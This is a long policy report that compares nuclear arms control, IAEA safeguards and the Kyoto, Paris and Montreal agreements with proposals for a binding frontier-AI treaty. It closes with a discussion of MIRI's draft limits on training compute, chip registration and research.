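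The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists 191 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That total includes North Korea, because the other parties have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not acknowledge having them. South Sudan, the only other UN member outside the treaty, has no nuclear weapons.

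North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors first examined its nuclear sites in 1992, they found that its account of how much plutonium it had made did not match their measurements. The next year it gave the three months' notice required to withdraw, but suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. A deal with the United States froze its reactor for several years. After the deal broke down, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would leave the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice. It tested a bomb in 2006.

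The inspectors had done their job, and governments had about ten years' warning. They offered North Korea fuel and reactors and later imposed sanctions through the Security Council, but none was willing to fight a war over its weapons program. Support for the sanctions has since weakened, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them.

Even so, there are nine nuclear powers today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. The United States also protected West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. But the treaty made giving up the bomb easier, since a country that did so could have some confidence that its neighbours had too.

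Countries began receiving help with peaceful nuclear technology in the 1950s under President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, and Summerscales notes that some used what they had learned to make weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Bengio's plan to give poorer countries a share of the benefits of AI could have a similar effect if it included training people to build frontier models. Giving them access to finished, safe models would be less risky.

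### How IAEA safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946, since it does not own the world's nuclear material and mostly checks countries' records.

A country under safeguards tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where. Plant operators record all the material that comes in, goes out or gets used up, and inspectors compare these records with their own measurements. Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

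The agency aims to notice in time if someone removes a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the type of uranium atom used in bombs. Both figures allow for some waste in manufacturing.

How quickly the agency needs to notice depends on how long the material would take to turn into a bomb. The goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium that somebody would first have to extract from used reactor fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

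Measurements are never exact, and small errors matter at a big plant. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. An error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Accounting alone could not rule out a theft on that scale, so the agency also needs the cameras and seals.

Iraq exposed a worse problem, which was that the agency could check whether a country's declarations were correct but had little power to find out what was missing from them. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha to check the fuel it had declared. The material Iraq had declared was mostly where it was supposed to be, but other buildings at Tuwaitha held part of a secret weapons programme. The inspectors found out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security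 Council gave them the right to search almost anywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air as inspectors photographed lorries carrying away equipment for enriching uranium.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each country can accept or refuse. A country that accepts it has to report on much more, including its uranium mines and any factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice or less and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. Iran stopped applying it in 2021, so inspectors may lack these powers in the countries that worry them most.

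The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected only the nuclear sites that countries declared, and it discovered this gap only after the 1991 Gulf War, 34 years after its founding. An AI agency that inspected only declared data centres and training runs would start with the same gap.

### Limits on American and Russian weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, negotiated separately over the weapons they already had.

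| Agreement | What it limited | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers, at roughly the numbers already built or under construction | Expired in 1977, though both countries kept to it for some years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Defences against missiles | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
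| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each country | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers for each country | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I limited launchers because satellites could count them. It did not limit warheads, which nobody could count from space, so the United States and the Soviet Union added more by putting several on each missile. An AI treaty that limited only training compute would encourage a similar workaround, because developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more compute each time someone uses it.

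The world total reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986, fourteen years after SALT I. It is now about 12,000, nearly nine in ten of them American or Russian. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit the reductions to a series of agreements that had support from both American parties. The end of the Cold War probably mattered at least as much, since neither government still needed so many weapons. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range warheads by announcement, without a treaty or inspections. Non-binding promises can therefore achieve a lot between governments that are already on good terms.

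New START survived for a while despite bad relations between the United States and Russia. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data because of American support for Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) reports that US officials still judged that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale, though it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during 2024. The officials relied on satellites and other intelligence, and they knew what to look for because the treaty had already provided more than a decade of shared data. A new AI treaty would start without such data.

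### The nuclear treaties in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year without checks. Donald Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me" but did not take up the offer. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits long-range American and Russian weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading warheads from storage, though it thinks such a large increase is highly unlikely.

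The Trump administration wants the next agreement to include China, which is expanding its arsenal. China refuses because it still has far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient", and notes that the same countries have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks among the three, according to *Рябков* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet RT the day after the meeting.

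The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference about every five years. This year's ended on 22 May without an agreed statement, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, blame disagreements among a handful of countries, including Iran and the United States. The United States accused Iran of enriching uranium far beyond civilian needs and keeping inspectors out. Iran replied that the United States and Israel, both nuclear powers, had attacked it twice in less than eight months. The treaty is still legally in force, but other governments may notice that Iran was attacked while it was a member, whereas North Korea left, built bombs and avoided attack.

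Delegates also removed a reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons as they shortened the draft to try to reach consensus. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments find it fairly easy to reject the idea of letting an algorithm decide to launch nuclear weapons, yet have not made formal commitments against it. If delegates could not agree to keep the reference to human control, a detailed agreement on frontier AI will be very hard to reach by consensus among 191 countries.

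During the Cold War, the superpowers tried to keep nuclear talks apart from their other disputes. Russia now says it will discuss arms control only as part of its whole relationship with the United States. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. It would probably also link AI talks to Taiwan and to American limits on selling it advanced chips.

### What carries over to AI

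A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a frontier model needs advanced chips, all of which are hard to make. But the planners of 1946 chose the wrong material to control, because enriching uranium turned out to be harder than finding it. Chips could also become less important if, as Bengio fears, training comes to need far fewer of them. The drafters of an AI treaty should therefore expect to change what it controls.

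Shared fear also helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach agreements. They came close to war over Cuba in October 1962 and signed the test ban the following August. Both also feared that more countries would get the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to prevent that, has outlasted almost every cap on their own weapons. If China and the United States agree on AI, their agreement may likewise concern what everyone else is allowed to build. That would keep dangerous models away from terrorists but would do little about a race between the two countries.

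Scientists did some of the early work toward the nuclear agreements. Einstein and Russell issued a manifesto on nuclear weapons in 1955, and two years later about thirty scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the resulting Pugwash conferences with influencing the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other treaties. Gardels also compares the conferences with the meetings of Western and Chinese AI scientists that Bengio and Hinton have joined.

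The record for the test ban is more mixed. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists recommended sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would reduce the need for inspectors. Khrushchev liked the idea, but Kennedy's advisers thought the two or three stations Khrushchev had in mind were far too few, and negotiations for a wider ban failed. Governments took up the idea about thirty years later, when they included a worldwide network of monitoring stations in the 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests. The network already works, although the treaty is not in force.

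*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by the nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda and James McKeon, reaches much the same conclusion. Panda and McKeon advise AI researchers to prepare methods of checking now, even if a treaty looks unlikely, and warn that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, which helped bring two old treaties on underground tests into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar on a harmless training run without waiting for a treaty.

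### Where the comparison fails

Hinton is right that AI, unlike the bomb, has too many good uses for any country to give it up, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. The plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and governments have argued for more than twenty years about which of the two Iran wanted. They have still managed to draw a line between a reactor and a warhead. An AI treaty would have to draw one between models that work in much the same way, and nobody knows exactly at what point a model becomes dangerous.

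Copying is a bigger problem. Nuclear accounting works because a store is 8 kilograms short after someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The thief could also give copies to everybody, whereas a stolen batch of plutonium can only make a limited number of bombs. IAEA-style accounting could therefore apply to chips, but it would be of almost no use for finished models.

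Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes themselves, so a president who signed an arms treaty could order the air force to obey it. With AI, governments would have to enforce a treaty on private companies that may know more about the technology than the regulators do. Safeguards already cover privately owned nuclear plants, which shows that governments can enforce an agreement on companies, but AI designs change every few months, much faster than those of nuclear plants. Perry World House argues that people often overstate both problems, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology and commercial standards are easier to cite in an agreement than secret military programmes. This is right about weapons, but a company could lose control of a model in its own laboratory long before any army adopted it.

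The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making any, which people who call for an IAEA for AI tend to overlook. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same inspections, and their arsenals are outside the system. An AI treaty, however, would have to put inspectors in the most advanced laboratories of the most powerful countries. Arms control between the United States and Russia is a closer match, but it has just collapsed. Panda notes that people who write about AI often confuse this kind of verification with the IAEA's.

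Nuclear diplomacy was also slow. The first test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima, the first limit on long-range missiles came after 27 years, and the number of warheads peaked after 41. Even if Hinton's estimate of a year or two to prepare for dangerous AI is ten times too short, governments would have to move faster than they did on nuclear weapons.

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be what a country gains by winning the race. By the time of SALT I, neither superpower could attack without expecting to be destroyed in return, so a few hundred extra missiles made little difference and both could safely stop building more. Daley doubts that this applies to AI. He argues that if a large enough lead gives a country a lasting and decisive advantage, the country in front has no incentive to accept monitoring.

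The years just after 1945 are a better guide to that situation than the 1970s. The United States had the only bombs and would not give them up until it was sure that other countries would not build their own, while the Soviet Union was determined to catch up before agreeing to limits. American leaders now talk about AI in a similar way. But the Americans of 1946 had no reason to fear that their own bombs would act against them. If today's leaders come to believe that they could win the race and then lose control of their AI, they will value being ahead much less.

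## What do the climate and ozone agreements show?

While arms control has to manage rivals' fear of one another, pollution treaties have to discourage free-riding, in which countries benefit from others' restraint without sharing the burden. A country that burns less coal pays for the change, but everyone benefits from the cooler climate. Hinton's complaint about European AI rules was similar, since Europe bears the burden of its caution while other countries share any safety that results. Governments have tried three main treaty designs to discourage free-riding.

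| | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Greenhouse gases | Greenhouse gases | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer |
| Binding duties | Emission limits, for rich countries only | Making a pledge and reporting on it | Dates for ending production and use |
| Penalty for staying out | None | None | No trade in the chemicals with members |
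| United States | Signed but never ratified | Has left twice | Has belonged from the start |
| Result | Members met their limits while world emissions rose | Emissions are growing more slowly, but pledges fall far short of the goals | Nearly 99 per cent of the banned chemicals are gone |

### Kyoto's binding targets

Kyoto gave each rich country a legal limit on its emissions for 2008 to 2012, on average about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits.

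In July 1997, before diplomats met in Kyoto, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that bound rich countries unless it also set limits for developing ones in the same period. President Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. An AI treaty that bound American laboratories and exempted Chinese ones would probably meet the same opposition.

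Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, counts 37 countries that committed to reducing emissions under the Kyoto Protocol. One of them, Canada, was emitting far more than its limit and gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave. Its government said leaving would save about 14 billion Canadian dollars it would otherwise have to spend on credits from other countries. The official penalty for missing a target was a stricter limit in the next period, which a country could avoid by not signing up for that period.

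The other 36 countries all complied. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that nine of them had emitted more than their limits and bought credits to cover the difference. Much of the overall reduction came from Russia and Eastern Europe, where heavy industry had collapsed in the early 1990s, before Kyoto existed. World emissions rose by about 30 per cent between 1990 and 2010, mostly in countries without limits. A treaty can therefore achieve very little even when its members comply almost perfectly.

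### Paris and its pledges

The Paris Agreement requires every country to submit a pledge, renew it every five years and report on its progress. But each country chooses its own target and breaks no law by missing it. This let President Barack Obama join without asking the Senate. On the last day of the talks, the Americans noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" lead with national targets. They insisted on "should", because a binding duty might have needed the Senate's approval.

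Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, but many have been late even in submitting their pledges. New pledges were due in February 2025, and Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one by that September.

The pledges are also too small. Governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme concluded that the world will pass 1.5°C for at least some decades. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the lowest path that would return temperatures to 1.5°C by 2100 requires a 45 per cent cut in emissions between 2025 and 2035, while the current pledges would deliver 11 to 15 per cent even if every country kept them. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the commitments put the world on course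 for 2.6°C of warming this century. Policies already in place lead to 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

The Paris Agreement may still have done some good. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. It is hard to know how much of this slowdown is due to the agreement, because solar panels became much cheaper over the same years.

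The United States first left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined under President Joe Biden three months later. President Trump then gave notice again, and Zaelke, in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, dates the second exit to 27 January 2026. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that this exit would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. No other country has left. The agreement could survive without the United States because other countries' pledges did not depend on the American one, but an AI treaty probably could not, since US companies train most of the leading models.

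### How Montreal worked

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to stop producing them by 1996, while poorer countries had longer.

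Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the protocol, and later could not buy refrigerators containing them from those countries. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) explains that by the early 1990s the protocol covered so much of the world economy that staying out had become very costly. China and India still refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country has since joined.

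The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts the fund among the protocol's main innovations, along with its procedure for tightening the rules. If all attempts at consensus fail, members can speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which also binds those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify. An AI treaty could divide decisions the same way, so that members could vote to lower a limit on training compute as methods improve, without another round of ratification.

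Industry helped once it had substitutes to sell. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had argued for years that alternatives were technically impossible, although it had studied substitutes in the 1970s and dropped the work when regulation looked unlikely. According to Third Bit, it announced workable substitutes shortly after governments signed the protocol. The ban was a good idea even though Du Pont expected to profit from it, much as David Sacks accuses Anthropic of trying to profit from AI regulation.

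The results for ozone are far better than those for the climate. By the UN's count, countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned chemicals. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026), citing a World Meteorological Organization bulletin, reported that the Antarctic ozone hole in 2025 was among the smallest in decades. Full recovery will take several more decades. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) warns that it could come up to ten years late, partly because of rising emissions from chemicals that the protocol still allows factories to use as ingredients.

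There has been cheating too. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling more slowly than it should, and they traced much of the excess to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and the emissions dropped. The scientists could detect the emissions from outside the country because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, but secretly training an AI model leaves no such trace.

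Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than climate change. Carbon Neutrality Canada points out that it involved a single sector of the economy and that substitutes were available, whereas greenhouse gases come from nearly everything people do. The Montreal Protocol's expected benefits also far exceeded its costs. American officials estimated at the time that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion over the following decades, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. They put the benefits at more than $1.3 trillion even if the United States acted alone. The Senate approved the protocol by 83 to 0, and nine years later it voted 95 to 0 against Kyoto's terms.

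### The scientific panels

Both sets of treaties rely on scientific panels, and many people want something similar for AI. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. Its volunteer scientists review published research, and the panel does none of its own. They describe the likely effects of different policies without recommending any. Governments then approve the summary line by line. This makes it awkward for them to reject the science afterwards, but it is slow, and the latest full round of reports took from 2015 to 2023.

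The ozone treaty's own panel reports every four years. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes these assessments as a direct scientific input to the Montreal process, so members who want to tighten the rules can use recent findings.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that several proposals for AI combine features of the IPCC with those of bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concludes from the climate record that governance should be forward-looking and change as the science does. Bengio's International AI Safety Report already does part of the IPCC's job for AI, and the UN now has a panel on AI too. The safety report comes out much more often than the IPCC's, and governments can comment on it but do not approve each line. This is better for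 AI, because an eight-year review would describe systems no longer in use.

But a panel can do little about free-riding. The IPCC has given clear warnings for decades, yet emissions kept rising because cutting them costs money. Governments acted on a serious risk when they signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the case when it lists clear scientific consensus among the conditions that made the protocol possible. AI researchers disagree more than ozone scientists did, but waiting for them all to agree would set a higher standard than governments used in 1987.

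### Barrett's self-enforcing agreements

The economist Scott Barrett explained why treaties like Kyoto disappoint. Nobody can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, looked for agreements that countries would keep out of self-interest alone. He found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

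A simple version of the theory has ten equal countries. A country that restrains itself loses 3.5 units but gives each of the ten, including itself, 1 unit. No country would act alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. But if all ten acted, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

Suppose that countries first decide whether to join an agreement, and the members then restrain themselves only if this leaves them better off as a group.

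| Members | Gain for each member if they act | Gain for each outsider if they act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders |

If the agreement had only three members, they would lose by acting, so they would not act. Four members would gain 0.5 each. If one of the four left, the other three would stop acting, and the country that left would get nothing instead of 0.5, so no member leaves. An outsider that joined as the fifth member would gain 1.5, but it already gains 4 without acting, so no outsider joins.

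Groups of more than four countries don't last, because each member gains more by leaving. In a group of ten, a country would gain 9 from the other nine's restraint if it left, compared with 6.5 if it stayed. Once only four members are left, the ten countries together gain 26 out of a possible 65. Every country would also rather be one of the six outsiders, so each has a reason to wait for others to join first.

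With a hundred countries, the stable group would still have four members, although each country could gain 96.5 if all took part. With ten countries, raising the cost of restraint to 9.5 would get all of them to join, because nine would no longer find it worthwhile without the tenth. But each would gain only 0.5. Wide membership is therefore not evidence that a treaty achieves much.

Harstad analyzes a version in which members also choose how much to cut, and finds that the stable group never has more than three members. He notes that real agreements are often much bigger. One possible reason is that the theory assumes the remaining members will carry on after a country leaves. If a government expects others to leave too, it has more reason to stay.

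Penalties can also make a group grow. In the example, suppose that once four countries have joined, each country outside loses 3 in trade. A fifth country then gains only 1 by staying out but 1.5 by joining, so it joins. The sixth country and each one after it join for the same reason, until all ten are in. Montreal's trade limits worked roughly this way.

### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize, wanted to do the same for the climate. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that members agree on a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea in a computer model that divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if it gains from joining.

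Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, the club mostly failed because cutting emissions was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff.

Nordhaus estimated that, with a carbon price of $25 and the other rich countries already in the club, joining without a penalty for non-members would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff on non-members, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off. He also started the model with Kyoto's original members and no penalties. Their cooperation collapsed every time, and he concluded that Kyoto "was doomed from the start".

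In the model, members profit from the tariffs they charge, so they are willing to impose them. In reality, the countries facing those tariffs would probably retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation, but the governments that expected to pay the tariffs would also have to agree to the change. The Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* adds that members would struggle to agree on a carbon price, because it depends on how much people today care about future harm. Nobody has set up such a club. The European Union now charges for the carbon emitted in making some imports, such as steel and cement. But Nordhaus found that charges of this type do little to make other countries join, since most emissions come from producing things sold at home, such as electricity.

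### Could one defector undo everyone's restraint?

The benefit of climate policy depends on countries' total emissions cuts. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so if only four countries out of ten cut their emissions, the world still benefits from those cuts.

Preventing loss of control may be different. If one country builds a superintelligence and cannot control it, the other nine may have restrained themselves for nothing. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Eradicating smallpox was one, because the disease could have spread again from the last country that had it.

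Suppose instead that each country gets 10 if all ten restrain themselves and nothing otherwise, and that a country that restrains itself still gives up 3.5. Countries no longer gain by free-riding, since a country that leaves gets nothing instead of 6.5. Full membership is now stable, but so is a world in which no country restrains itself, because none will give up 3.5 if it expects another to cheat. If the countries decide independently, each would need to be about 89 per cent sure of each of the other nine before restraint was worthwhile. With only one other country, 35 per cent would be enough.

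This suggests counting the countries that could build the most dangerous AI, rather than all the members of the UN. Until another country caught up, an agreement among those few could provide most of the benefit, even if 180 others stayed out. Finke thinks that a capable outsider emerging would be among the most likely legal grounds for leaving an AI treaty. He recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that they could stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would not include a right to withdraw.

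An AI treaty can be well worth having even if not everybody joins. The weakest-link view assumes that a defector will build superintelligence and then lose control of it, but neither is certain. If ten laboratories each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 40 per cent. It would fall to about 23 per cent if five of them stopped. The reduction would be smaller if those five were the most careful, and could disappear if the rest hurried to take advantage.

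Eradicating smallpox was also easier because no country wanted the disease, whereas a government may want superintelligence if it believes the system it builds will obey it. Passive loss of control looks more like climate change, since each country that hands decisions to machines adds a little to the problem.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The claims about speed and competition seem right, but for now far fewer actors produce frontier AI than emit greenhouse gases. In this respect, frontier AI is closer to CFCs, which a few dozen companies made.

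### Substitutes and trade

People who bought CFCs lost little when the chemicals disappeared, because other gases could also keep refrigerators cold. There are some possible substitutes for more powerful AI, too. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins can help to find drugs without being able to run a company or hack into its computers. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. Today's models could also substitute for stronger ones, at least for a while, and Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would let people keep using them.

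None of these would fully replace what companies are trying to build. Frontier AI is valuable because it can work alone on almost any task, and that ability is also much of what makes it dangerous. Du Pont's record is a reason to doubt companies that say a safer product is impossible. But Du Pont's chemists already had candidate substitutes to work on, while nobody yet has a reliable design for a superintelligence that stays under control.

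Substitutes can also do harm. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone, but some of these warm the planet thousands of times more per tonne than carbon dioxide does. In 2016, governments agreed to phase them down under an amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The International Ozone Commission expects the amendment to avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. An AI treaty would likewise need to be able to cover new dangers, including any that arise from the safer systems it had encouraged.

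Finke's comparison shows that a country can give a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement after three years and the Montreal Protocol after four. The United States has left Paris twice, but no country has ever left Montreal. This suggests that what a country loses by staying out of a treaty matters more than the legal terms of exit. A country that stays out of an AI treaty could lose access to advanced chips, which might hurt it more than a tariff.

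But the penalty has to be larger than what a country gives up by joining. Nordhaus's tariffs failed when carbon cost $100 a ton, and a government that expects superintelligence to make it rich and safe from its enemies would think it was giving up far more than that. In the ten-country example, the penalty on outsiders must exceed 2.5, which is the cost of restraint minus the benefit a country gets from its own restraint. If a substitute lowered the cost from 3.5 to 2, a penalty of just over 1 would be enough.

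## What would a binding AI treaty say?

The size of the penalty an AI treaty needs depends on what the treaty makes countries give up. The strictest of the existing drafts would halt frontier AI for decades, while the mildest would only make governments warn one another before a big training run.

The fullest draft treaty is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who published its fifteen articles with a commentary in November 2025. MIRI published a much shorter version, the *Summary*, in May 2026. Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers best guesses, which negotiators would have to revise.

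### The training limits

The MIRI agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the draft limits the compute used for training. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent.

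| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Only with advance approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of extra training for a finished model | Forbidden |

In the middle band, a developer would first hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and officials could examine the model during training and order a pause if its abilities worried them. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized language model would therefore need permission from both the United States and China.

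The upper limit is low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly twenty times as much compute, and MIRI cites an estimate that companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They argue that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and that a limit set too high could be disastrous. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, which forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

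The AI agreement would not make anyone scrap an existing model, partly because nobody could recall weights that were already public. Companies could still train specialised systems, such as those for driving or medicine, and officials could let these exceed the limit. But companies could no longer release a more capable general model every few months.

### Chips and research

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, put it in a declared site and register it. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. Companies would still own their data centres, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move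 it into a larger centre and use it over the internet.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the forbidden level of 10^24. One unregistered cluster would therefore be impractically slow. Ten such clusters could reach the forbidden level in about ten weeks if they lost no efficiency by working together, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research into training a model across scattered sites.

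The treaty would also restrict research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. A research office would divide this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, publish or teach. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

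Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research but consider it necessary. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a limit on compute alone would gradually stop working. A single discovery can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

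Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent American law on nuclear weapons, which since 1946 has treated some information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. US courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. A ban on AI research would probably face a harder fight, because many people do AI research and they have published openly for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences.

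The draft also controls the training of new models more closely than the use of existing ones, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. This gap has since widened. A year later, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only light supervision. A country could run thousands of copies of a permitted model on registered chips to look for better training methods, so inspectors would have to check what the models were working on as well as whether anybody was training a new one. Governments have waited, which Scher and colleagues warned would make controls more invasive.

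### Who would run the agreement

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first and perhaps only members. It could make new decisions only if both countries agreed. A technical body under the Council would keep the registers, test models and propose changes to the limits. The head of that body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

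Other countries could join but would have little power. They could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them, and an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, a country without nuclear weapons can at least refuse to ratify a change.

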